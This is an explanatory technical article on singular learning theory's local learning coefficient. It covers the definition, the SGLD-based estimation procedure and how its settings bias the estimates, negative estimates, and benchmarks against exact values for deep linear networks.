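# How reliable are estimates of the local learning coefficient in real neural networks?

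## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes the loss of a neural network near a particular setting of its weights. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss is reduced. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same results. Its exact value is known for only a few families of models. For other models, researchers in AI alignment and interpretability estimate it by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. They interpret rises and falls in the estimate during training as signs that the network's internal workings are changing. The reliability of these estimates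 depends on how close they are to the true LLC, which has an exact definition.

A network with d parameters (also called weights, the numbers adjusted during training) corresponds to a point w in a d-dimensional space. Its loss L(w) is its average error over all the data it could be given, where the error on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the same average over the n examples collected. A minimum w* is a point where no nearby point has lower loss. The posterior is the Bayesian probability distribution over w given the data, and it is proportional to the prior times e^(−n·Lₙ(w)).

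Classical statistics assumes that every change of parameters changes the model's behaviour. This assumption fails for neural networks. For example, a ReLU unit passes its input on when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If you double all the weights leading into the unit, along with its bias, and halve all the weights leading out, the network computes exactly what it did before. A degeneracy is a direction like this one, along which the parameters can change with little or no change in loss. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls the rescaling boring because it can be predicted from the architecture alone. He is interested in degeneracies that vary across parameter space because different ways of solving a task leave the weights free to change by different amounts.

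### Volume near a minimum

Draw a small ball around w*, small enough that no point inside it has a lower loss than w* itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through the rate at which this volume vanishes as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

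V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which adds a slowly varying logarithmic factor when it exceeds 1. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

In a network with two parameters whose loss near the origin is w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. More generally, if the loss curves upward in all d directions at a minimum, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose d axes each have a length proportional to √ε, and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Such a non-degenerate minimum therefore has λ = d/2, half the parameter count. In Murfet's example of a ten-parameter model whose loss is a sum of only eight squares, two directions don't affect the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

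For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, again at the origin, the calculation is easier if both parameters range between −1 and 1. Using this square instead of a ball changes the constant but not the exponent. The loss is below ε wherever |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂², which includes every value of w₁ in the square when |w₂| is smaller than ε^(1/4). Adding the areas for |w₂| below and above ε^(1/4) gives exactly 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

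If the loss is w₁ raised to the power 2k₁, times w₂ raised to 2k₂, and so on, λ is the smallest of the fractions 1/(2k₁), 1/(2k₂), …, and m is the number of parameters that tie for the smallest. For w₁²w₂⁴ the fractions are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A tie occurs in a very simple network where one weight feeds another, so that the output is w₁w₂x, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². At the origin, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and for a loss of exactly w₁²w₂² the area is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε), where the logarithm reflects the multiplicity of 2.

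The exponent can also be read as an amount of information. It takes k bits to specify a region that fills a fraction 1/2^k of a space. Halving a small tolerance ε multiplies V(ε) by about 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters well enough to halve the error. Each halving takes one extra bit at the minimum of w₁² + w₂² and a quarter of a bit at the minimum of w₁²w₂⁴.

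These results hold in the limit of small ε, and how small ε must be depends on the function. The slope of log V against log ε, calculated from the exact areas above, gives the apparent exponent at a given tolerance. For w₁²w₂⁴, the slope is about 0.20 at ε = 0.01 and 0.24 at ε = 0.0001, approaching the true λ of 0.25. For w₁²w₂², the logarithm in the area formula makes convergence much slower, and the slope is still 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, compared with a true λ of 0.5. Any procedure that probes a real network at a finite tolerance has the same difficulty, and for real networks no formula for the volume is known.

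In a regular model (one that meets the classical assumptions), λ is d/2 regardless of the data. In a singular model, it also depends on the process that generated the data. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) illustrates this with experiments on a simple family of small networks, in which the coefficient rose as the true distribution became more complex relative to the model. The same weights can therefore have a different LLC on different data.

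### What the Hessian misses

An older method describes the region around a minimum with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If every curvature is positive, the Hessian gives the volume of the low-loss region directly. This generally fails for neural networks. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) point out in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that many of the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions), often most of them, are zero in practice. A quadratic approximation with a zero curvature predicts an infinite volume. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the zeros, which makes the predicted volume very large instead of infinite. The prediction is still wrong, because higher-order terms limit the volume and the Hessian doesn't include them.

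The number of zero curvatures does not determine λ either. The losses w₁², which does not depend on w₂, and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with one positive curvature and one zero. But the low-loss region of w₁² + w₂⁴ has a width proportional to ε^(1/2) in one direction and to ε^(1/4) in the other, so its λ is 3/4, while the λ of w₁² is 1/2. The rank of the Hessian (the number of non-zero curvatures) determines how many directions are flat to second order, but it does not distinguish a quartic direction, where the loss eventually rises, from a perfectly flat one.

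The rank is still worth something, because it bounds λ. With d₁ for the rank,

d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4

The lower bound is an established result. The forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* gives a proof of the upper bound, reports finding no earlier statement of it, and includes a request for readers to look for mistakes. The bounds are close together when few curvatures are zero. In a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, they place λ between 50,000 and 275,000, a range too wide to settle many questions. Lau and colleagues applied their sampling method to an image classifier with 1.9 million parameters and got estimates of around 1,000, whereas λ would be 950,000 at a non-degenerate minimum. No exact value is known for that classifier to compare with the estimates.

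Another advantage of the LLC over curvature is that it does not depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as above, changes the curvatures but not the network's behaviour, which has undermined several Hessian-based measures of flatness. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, and this cannot alter the exponent of ε. The argument requires the limit as ε goes to zero, because the volume V(ε) at any fixed tolerance does change with the coordinates.

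### Accuracy against degeneracy

The exponent matters for learning because it decides how much of the posterior a region can hold. The free energy Fₙ of a region is the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight (before one rescales the posterior to add up to one), so a low free energy means a probable region. Watanabe's central result, which Lau and colleagues carry over to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, is that for large n

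Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

with a further term −(m − 1) log log n when the multiplicity exceeds 1, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. The factor e^(−n·L(w)) hardly varies among points whose loss lies within about 1/n of the minimum, and it falls off quickly beyond them. The region's weight is therefore roughly e^(−n·L(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Take the negative logarithm and the two terms appear. More data thus has the effect of a tighter tolerance.

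The formula's accuracy term grows in proportion to n and its degeneracy term only as log n, so a simpler but less accurate solution can dominate the posterior at smaller n before a more accurate one replaces it. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B and an LLC lower by 10. A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01·n is less than 10·log n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, B dominates, and the switch is sharp because the posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The crossing point is only a rough estimate because the formula drops the bounded terms. Murfet concedes in the AXRP interview that these terms could in principle keep the predicted jumps from occurring in real systems at all.

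When solutions have equal loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ once n is large enough. *Patterning* (2026) restates this as the principle of internal model selection. Lau and colleagues give a two-parameter example, the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the isolated point (0, 0). As data accumulate, the posterior gathers around the isolated point, even though the line contains infinitely many perfect solutions. This is because the loss rises as the eighth power of the distance from the point, which gives λ = 1/4, but as the square of the distance from the line, which gives λ = 1/2.

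The free energy formula requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. It also requires the model to satisfy "relative finite variance", which limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and others can fluctuate for a given average. This second condition holds when some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns Bayesian learning, in which a posterior shifts as examples arrive, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which moves one set of weights downhill a small batch of data at a time. Murfet says that the step from the Bayesian process to training has no rigorous justification at present. It is a reasonable guess that can be tested, and any interpretation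 of an LLC curve recorded during training depends more on such tests than on the theorem.

### Origins

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 as a global quantity, a single number for a whole model and data distribution. It equals the smallest λ among the optimal parameters. Algebraic geometers already knew the exponent as the real log canonical threshold. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Watanabe was the first to connect it to statistical learning, using Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which lets a complicated loss be rewritten locally as a product of powers like those above. He showed that the coefficient sets the leading term of the free energy, and that the leading term of the generalisation error in Bayesian learning is λ/n. In 2023, Lau, Murfet and Wei introduced a version for a single trained network and a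 way to estimate it at scale. Their paper appeared in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, under the title *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

By then, AI alignment researchers were using the coefficient. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which followed a 2023 meeting between singular learning theorists and alignment researchers, set out an agenda for studying how structure forms inside networks during training. *Developmental Interpretability* includes detecting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among the agenda's aims. Researchers can write tests for the capabilities they already know to fear. A number computed from the weights and the data, with no prior idea of the mechanism, would be valuable for detecting changes that nobody thought to test for and that the loss curve does not show. Hoogland and van Wingerden make this case in *You're Measuring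 Model Complexity Wrong*, where they explain that two networks with different λ must differ in kind, although two networks with the same λ may also differ. That inference holds for the true coefficient, but two estimates may also differ because of the sampler.

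## How the estimate is made, and what each setting does

An LLC estimate is a scaled difference between two losses. One is the reference loss, Lₙ(w*), at the trained weights. The other is the average loss over points that a random sampler visits close to w*. The estimate carries a hat, λ̂, to distinguish it from the true λ:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

Here E is the average over the sampled points, and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favors low losses. When random displacements barely raise the loss, λ̂ is small, as it should be at a degenerate minimum. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues derive the formula from the free energy through a series of replacements. Each replacement makes the calculation easier but removes part of its theoretical justification.

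### From the free energy to the formula

Applied to a small ball around w* and solved for λ, the large-n approximation of the free energy gives an ideal estimator:

λ̂ = (Fₙ − n·Lₙ(w*)) / log n

Even this is exact only in the limit, and the error from the terms missing from the approximation shrinks slowly as n grows. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so missing terms that add up to 5 in the free energy Fₙ shift the estimate by 0.36. The larger problem is that nobody can compute Fₙ for a real network, because it requires integrating over a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights.

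Sampling is more practical, but it is hard to confine a sampler to a ball with a sharp edge. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a tether, a Gaussian weight that falls off smoothly with distance from w*. The sampler then aims at the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

A larger γ tethers each weight more strongly to its trained value. If the loss had no effect, the tether alone would keep each weight within about 1/√γ of that value. Papers differ on whether to include the factor of ½. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) leaves it out, which makes the tether twice as strong for the same γ.

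The free energy theorem applies to a bounded region, but a Gaussian weight is positive everywhere, so if a better minimum exists far away, the tethered distribution will eventually move there as n grows with γ fixed. Lau and colleagues show that the tethered free energy has its own log n coefficient. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the conditions to future work.

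The free energy is the logarithm of an integral, but a sampler produces averages. Watanabe connected the two in 2013 with the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Let F(β) be the free energy when the loss has weight β. Its derivative is the average of n·Lₙ(w) at that β, and F(0) is zero because only the prior remains. F(1), the free energy we need, is therefore the mean of those averages as β runs from 0 to 1, and at some β in between the average equals F(1) exactly. Watanabe proved that β = 1/log n achieves this to leading order. Substituting the average at that β for Fₙ in the ideal estimator gives the formula at the start of this section.

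The volume law gives the same formula more directly. Suppose there is no tether and the volume of points with excess loss below s is exactly proportional to s^λ. The density of points with excess loss s is then proportional to s^(λ−1), and the sampler weights them by e^(−nβs). The sampled excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying its average by nβ gives λ. The excess loss scaled by nβ also has variance λ. At λ = 1,000, single draws have a standard deviation of about 32, and a few hundred independent draws would estimate the average to within a few units.

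In the volume argument, any β works as long as nβ is large enough for the power law to hold. β is set as low as 1/log n because the training loss differs from the true loss by random fluctuations, which matter less when β is smaller. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's statement of Watanabe's theorem, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. If the model can also reproduce the true distribution, the variance is at most about λβ₀/(2 log n). For λ = 1,000, β₀ = 1 and a million data points, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 6.

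The theorem assumes an exact average over the distribution and a w* that minimises the true loss. In practice, w* comes from training on the same data that the estimate uses. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the data is a drawback in principle, but they saw no harm from it in their tests on deep linear networks.

### From the formula to an algorithm

Langevin dynamics combines a pull downhill with random noise. In continuous time, and under mild conditions, a point moving this way visits each region as often as the distribution p(w) prescribes. A computer has to take finite steps, which introduce errors. Traditional samplers correct the errors by accepting or rejecting each step, and they compute every gradient over the whole dataset. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, accepts every step and computes the gradient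 on a small random batch. Its update is

Δw = −(ε/2)·[nβ·∇Lₘ(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + √ε·η

where Lₘ is the average loss on a batch of m examples and η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The step size ε has nothing to do with the loss tolerance that shares its letter in the definition of the LLC. It sets both the length of the downhill move and the amount of noise.

Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that sampling with small-batch gradients is no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the SGLD estimate probably remains biased even asymptotically, by an amount that depends on the step size. The existing convergence theorems for SGLD also don't cover the degenerate losses that researchers use it on.

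One more shortcut concerns the losses themselves. Computing a gradient on a batch also gives the loss on that batch, so the algorithm averages these batch losses instead of evaluating the full loss at every point:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start the sampler at w*.
2. Draw a batch, and record its average loss at the current weights.
3. Move the weights by the SGLD update.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps. The recorded losses form the loss trace.
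5. Discard the burn-in, the early part of the trace before the losses level off, and average the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at w* over the full dataset, and multiply by nβ.

A batch loss is correct on average but noisy, and the factor nβ magnifies the noise. With a million data points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 512 of them has a standard deviation of 0.044, which becomes about 3,200 when multiplied by nβ. Averaging over many batches reduces this error. Lau and colleagues also shuffle the data once and work through it in consecutive batches, so each full pass includes every example equally often.

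The same noise can do more harm in the reference loss, because a single error there shifts the whole estimate. Step 6 avoids this noise by using the full dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead subtract the loss on the first batch, which is safe only if batch losses at w* hardly vary.

### What the tether and temperature count

One case has an exact answer. Let the loss near w* be ½(c₁w₁² + c₂w₂² + …), with every curvature cᵢ positive and w* at the origin. Under the tethered distribution, each wᵢ is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβcᵢ + γ). The average loss in that direction is half of cᵢ times the variance, so a perfect sampler returns

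λ̂ = ½ Σ nβcᵢ/(nβcᵢ + γ)

The true LLC is ½ for each direction, however small its curvature. Take three parameters with curvatures 1, 0.001 and 0.00001, and a million data points. The true LLC is 1.5, and the estimate depends on the settings:

| Settings | Share of c = 1 | Share of c = 0.001 | Share of c = 0.00001 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, β = 1/log n | 0.499 | 0.210 | 0.004 | 0.71 |
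| γ = 1, β = 1/log n | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.210 | 1.20 |
| γ = 100, β = 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.89 |

With γ = 100 and the theoretically recommended temperature, the estimate is less than half the true value, even with perfect sampling. The tether and the temperature together determine how much each direction contributes. A direction with curvature γ/(nβ), about 0.0014 in the first row, contributes half its share. Directions with much higher curvature contribute nearly their full share, and those with much lower curvature contribute almost nothing.

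A direction with zero curvature can still contribute to the estimate. For example, a fourth parameter with loss w⁴ has a true share of 0.25 and would contribute 0.22 under the settings of the first row. The contribution depends on how much the loss rises within the tether's reach, here a distance of about 0.1, so the estimator measures degeneracy at that scale. The missing shares bias the result as an estimate of the true λ. Someone who only wants to know how many directions matter at that scale can accept them, but should then report γ and nβ along with the estimate.

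The tether also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, although the true LLC does not. If the second parameter is measured in units ten times as large, its curvature rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and its share in the first row rises from 0.21 to 0.49. Lau and colleagues tested this on small networks by applying the ReLU rescaling to two adjacent layers, with factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant within sampling error, but only because the sampler's step length in each layer was set by hand to match the rescaling. In ordinary use the right factors are unknown, and the sampler would have to estimate them.

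Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10. If γ is too small, the sampler can move away to other solutions, and if it is too large, the Gaussian term outweighs the gradient of the loss, so the estimate reflects the Gaussian more than the network.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes that n and the inverse temperature β enter the estimate only through their product, so a reported β means little without n. If nβ is too small, the sampler reaches losses too high for the local shape of the minimum to apply, and directions in which the loss rises gently count for less in the estimate. If nβ is too large, the estimate depends more on the quirks of the particular dataset, and the sampler needs smaller steps to stay stable.

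### Step size, chain length and batches

A chain is one run of the sampler. In the quadratic case, a chain that starts at w* and takes small steps has built up, after t steps, a fraction

1 − e^(−ε(nβc + γ)t)

of the eventual share of a direction with curvature c. Steep directions fill up quickly and flat ones slowly. With γ = 1, β = 1/log n and ε = 10⁻⁶, the direction of curvature 1 reaches 63% of its share in 14 steps, while the direction of curvature 0.00001 needs about 580,000.

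A chain that is too short therefore underestimates the LLC, and the loss trace may not show this. After 50,000 steps in this example, the estimate is about 1.01 and still rising toward 1.21. It rises by less than 1% over the last 5,000 of those steps, too little to see amid the scatter of individual draws. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the trace is truly flat, and warn that a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also advise discarding everything before the trace levels off, because the low early losses pull the average down. In their experiments on deep linear networks and image classifiers, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

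A short chain can keep the sampler local even when the tether is too weak to do so. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005 for its small transformers, with 4,000 steps per chain, of which the first 2,500 were burn-in. Under the update rule above, a tether this weak would take about two million steps to limit movement along a perfectly flat direction. In 4,000 steps the sampler drifts about 0.45 along that direction, whereas the tether would allow 10. Only directions with a curvature above roughly 0.17 have time to build up most of their share of the estimate, although the dividing line γ/(nβ) is about 0.0003.

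The same arithmetic applies to the 1.9-million-parameter image classifier whose estimates were around 1,000. Lau and colleagues sampled it with γ = 100 and 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵, on 60,000 training images. If its directions behave like those in the quadratic example, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.04 to contribute half its share by the end of the chain. The true λ could be considerably higher than 1,000 if the network has many directions with low curvature.

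Long steps instead make the estimate too high. With exact gradients, finite steps inflate a direction's share by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(nβc + γ)/4). The sampler becomes unstable when ε(nβc + γ) reaches 4, which happens at ε = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the example with γ = 100. Beyond that point the weights grow without limit, and the program eventually returns "NaN" (not a number). In a range of step sizes below that point, the estimate is too high but still finite.

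The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction to be counted determines how many steps to take. Larger models tend to need smaller steps and more of them. Lau and colleagues used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for deep linear networks of about 1,000 parameters, and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those of about 100 million. Preconditioned samplers, such as the one in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, reduce the conflict between steep and flat directions by giving each parameter its own step size.

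Batch size affects how the sampler moves as well as the recorded losses. A batch gradient differs randomly from the full gradient, which adds to the noise that SGLD injects. If the gradients of single examples have variance v in some direction, the added variance is ε(nβ)²v/(4m) times the injected variance. When this ratio is not small, the sampler behaves as if it were at a higher temperature than intended, and the estimate tends to be too high. Larger batches and smaller steps both reduce the ratio.

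Running several chains shows how much the estimate varies between runs. Lau and colleagues ran four per network on the image classifier, and the transformer experiments used eight. Statisticians often test convergence by starting chains in different places and checking that they end up with the same distribution. LLC chains all start at w*, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of convergence. If every chain is too short by the same amount, they will all give the same underestimate.

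### Negative estimates

The true LLC is never negative, but estimates sometimes are. An estimate is negative when the average loss over the sampled points is lower than the loss at w*. Unless this is due to noise in the batch losses, the sampler has found points with lower loss than w*. Either w* was not a minimum, as is common before training has finished, or the chain moved to a different solution with lower loss.

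*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports this problem in a small network with several known solutions. The experiments had to use the same settings for every solution, because nobody could predict which one training would visit. Some chains left the solution they started at and dropped to one with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains.

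A better sampler does not fix the estimate when w* is not a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimated the LLC of a network with 20,601 parameters trained to solve a heat equation. It used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which is more exact than SGLD, on a fixed set of 256 data points. The loss was the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ is an assumed noise level, so a smaller σ acts like a higher β. At σ = 1 the estimates settled at about 9.5 across batch sizes, learning rates and random seeds. At σ = 0.1 they were slightly higher, and at σ = 0.01 they were often negative. Dividing σ by 100 multiplies loss differences by 10,000, so the sampler is drawn toward nearby weights with even slightly lower loss than the trained ones.

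Lau and colleagues list smaller steps, shorter chains and a stronger tether as remedies, but each risks exploring too little. Elsewhere in their guide, they write that using too many steps does not harm accuracy. That is true if the chain stays near w*, but a longer chain also has more chances to escape. If problems persist, they suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain, until the trace levels off.

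### Checking the step size

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known values of the coefficient, convergence is hard to measure and tuning can require substantial resources. A common check is to sweep the settings. In the transformer experiments, the researchers varied ε and nβ on a few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and looked for a plateau where the estimate no longer depended on ε. A plateau rules out the worst step-size errors, but it doesn't show that the estimate equals the true LLC. In the quadratic example, a perfect sampler with γ = 100 would also give a plateau, at 0.71 instead of 1.5.

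Lau and colleagues strongly recommend a different check, which they borrow from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a traditional sampler that corrects its steps. MALA accepts a proposed move from w to w′ with probability

min(1, p(w′)·q(w | w′) / [p(w)·q(w′ | w)])

where q(w′ | w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. If the steps were infinitely small, this would be 1. Larger steps cause larger errors, and MALA compensates by rejecting more moves. SGLD accepts every move anyway, but one can still calculate the probability as a warning signal. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95, and to save computation they suggest calculating it on about one step in twenty.

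Their preprint gives the correction the wrong way round: "Below this range, increase step size to avoid numerical error." It also recommends smaller steps above the range, to reduce the number of steps. Both recommendations contradict the explanation in the same appendix, which is that too large a step size makes the sampler unstable and a low acceptance ratio indicates large numerical errors. Furman and Lau's paper contains the same advice.

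The quadratic example confirms that the advice is reversed. For the direction of curvature 1, with γ = 100 and exact gradients, raising the step size ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the average acceptance probability from 0.998 to 0.95 to 0.80, and increases the overestimate of that direction's share from 2% to 22% to 119%. Smaller steps are therefore needed when the acceptance probability is low. When it is very high, the steps can be larger and the chain shorter.

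The 22% error at an acceptance probability of 0.95 is for a single direction. In a network with many steep directions, the errors combine in the acceptance ratio, so the same average implies a much smaller error in each direction. A high acceptance probability also doesn't show that the chain was long enough, because a sampler with tiny steps will score close to 1 while hardly leaving w*.

### Testing the small-batch shortcut

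Comparing SGLD with MALA also directly tests how much error the small batches introduce, because MALA uses the full dataset for every gradient and loss. Furman and Lau made this comparison on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and ten outputs. They chose the true weights w* at random, used the network with those weights to generate the correct outputs, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 points. Both samplers started from w*, with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n. SGLD used batches of 32 and γ = 1. The two estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD needed far less computation, especially on the larger datasets.

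In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which includes the same experiment, Lau and colleagues say the comparison put SGLD at a disadvantage because the other method used full gradients and full losses. But the test was easy for SGLD in another respect, because the outputs contained no noise. At w*, the network therefore makes no error on any example, and every batch has zero loss and zero gradient. Batches differ only once the sampler has moved away from w*, and they differ little near it. With real data, individual examples have errors that no weights can remove, and the factor nβ magnifies these errors.

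The comparison also cannot reveal errors that the two samplers share. Nobody knows the true LLC of this network, which has 800 weights, not counting biases. Both samplers used the same formula, temperature, starting point and small step size, so both estimates could have been too low if the samplers had too little time to explore directions in which the loss slopes gently. Agreement with MALA is good evidence that small batches introduced little error on noiseless data, but testing whether the estimates are close to λ requires networks for which λ is known.

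## Deep linear networks, where the true value is known

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinearity in between, so its N layers are equivalent to the single matrix W_N⋯W₂W₁. Its minima are highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes both layers but not their product. These networks are the main benchmark for LLC estimates because mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC values for networks of any size.

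In the tests, a target matrix B generates the correct outputs and the loss is the squared error. A minimum is then any set of layers whose product is B.

### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published the learning coefficient of every deep linear network that can represent its target exactly. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the result in a simpler form. The coefficient depends only on the widths H₀, H₁, …, H_N (including the input and output) and on r, the rank of B.

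First subtract r from every width to get Δᵢ = Hᵢ − r. Then select a set of ℓ + 1 narrow layers, with S for the sum of their Δᵢ, so that ℓΔᵢ is at most S for every layer in the set and greater than S for every layer outside it. The coefficient is

λ = ½[r(H₀ + H_N) − r²] + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ΣΔᵢ² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

where the sum runs over the selected layers and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ.

For a network with two weight matrices between three layers of width 10, and a target of rank 2, every Δᵢ is 8, all three layers belong to the set, ℓ = 2 and S = 24. The first term is ½(40 − 4) = 18, the second is 576/8 = 72, the third is 192/4 = 48, and the last is zero. So λ = 18 + 72 − 48 = 42. The network has 200 parameters, so a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 100.

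Extra parameters do little to raise the coefficient and can lower it. A single 10 × 10 matrix has λ = 50, half its parameter count. With the same target, a four-layer network of width 10 has λ = 38, and a ten-layer network of the same width, with 1,000 parameters, has λ = 36. Widening the hidden layer of the two-layer network from 10 units to 100 gives it 2,000 parameters but raises λ only from 42 to 50. Aoyagi also shows that adding a bias to every layer increases λ by half the number of outputs, because together the biases only shift the output by a constant vector.

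### One target, many LLCs

The formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all the minima. Other minima of the same network can have higher LLCs. Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, studied the shape of the whole set of minima. Their results let us calculate the LLC at each point in the set, which depends on the ranks of the individual layers and of the products of neighbouring layers.

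For the two-layer network of width 10, all of the following minima compute the same rank-2 matrix:

| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Non-zero curvatures | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 8 | 4 | 88 | 44 |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 42 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 42 |

Near each of the first three, the minima form a smooth surface, the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves the surface, and the LLC is half the number of those directions. The last minimum has the same LLC as the one above it, but its 36 curved directions contribute only 18 of the 42. The other 24 come from an 8 × 8 block in each of the two layers, where both blocks are zero. Changing either block alone has no effect on the product, and changing both raises the loss as the fourth power of the distance. A method based only on curvature would therefore rate these two minima as very different, although an accurate LLC estimate would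 be the same for both.

### The first test

*The Local Learning Coefficient* reported the first large comparison with Aoyagi's values. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 parameters to about 100 million. Networks in the smallest class had 2 to 5 layers with widths of 5 to 50, and those in the largest had 2 to 40 layers with widths of 500 to 3,000. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, then reduced each weight matrix to a random rank with probability one half. They used the resulting network both to generate the data and as the minimum w* at which they estimated the LLC.

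The datasets had 100,000 examples for the two smallest classes and a million for the others. The researchers used batches of 500, a tether of γ = 1 and a burn-in of 90% throughout, but tuned the step size and chain length for each class, with shorter steps and longer chains for larger networks.

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range of sizes. They also did so when Lau and colleagues first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and then sampled around the trained weights, as is done in practice. In deep networks λ is far below half the parameter count, so an estimator that only tracked the parameter count would have failed.

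The agreement may look closer than it is, because the main plots use logarithmic axes, on which an error of 20% is less than a tenth of the distance between 1,000 and 10,000. The shared settings also suited some networks in a class better than others. The average MALA acceptance probability, which falls when steps are too long, had a tail of low values, and the paper treats these as a possible sign of poor estimates. Some chains diverged. The paper reports between 93 and 100 runs for each of the first five classes and 54 for the largest, but available computing power also limited these counts, so they don't give a failure rate.

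A larger problem is that the comparison used the wrong true value for some of the networks. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at a randomly generated minimum and compared it with the smallest LLC of any minimum. They point out this difference and say they don't expect the LLC to vary much between minima, but are not certain. The table above shows how much it can vary. About half the time, their procedure gives a two-layer network one full-rank and one reduced-rank matrix. If the width is 10 and the reduced rank is 2, the true LLC is 50, but the formula gives 42. A perfect estimate would then look 19% too high, and an estimate that was 16% too low would look perfect. Short chains and the tether both tend to make estimates too low, so this discrepancy could hide the errors that the test is meant to detect.

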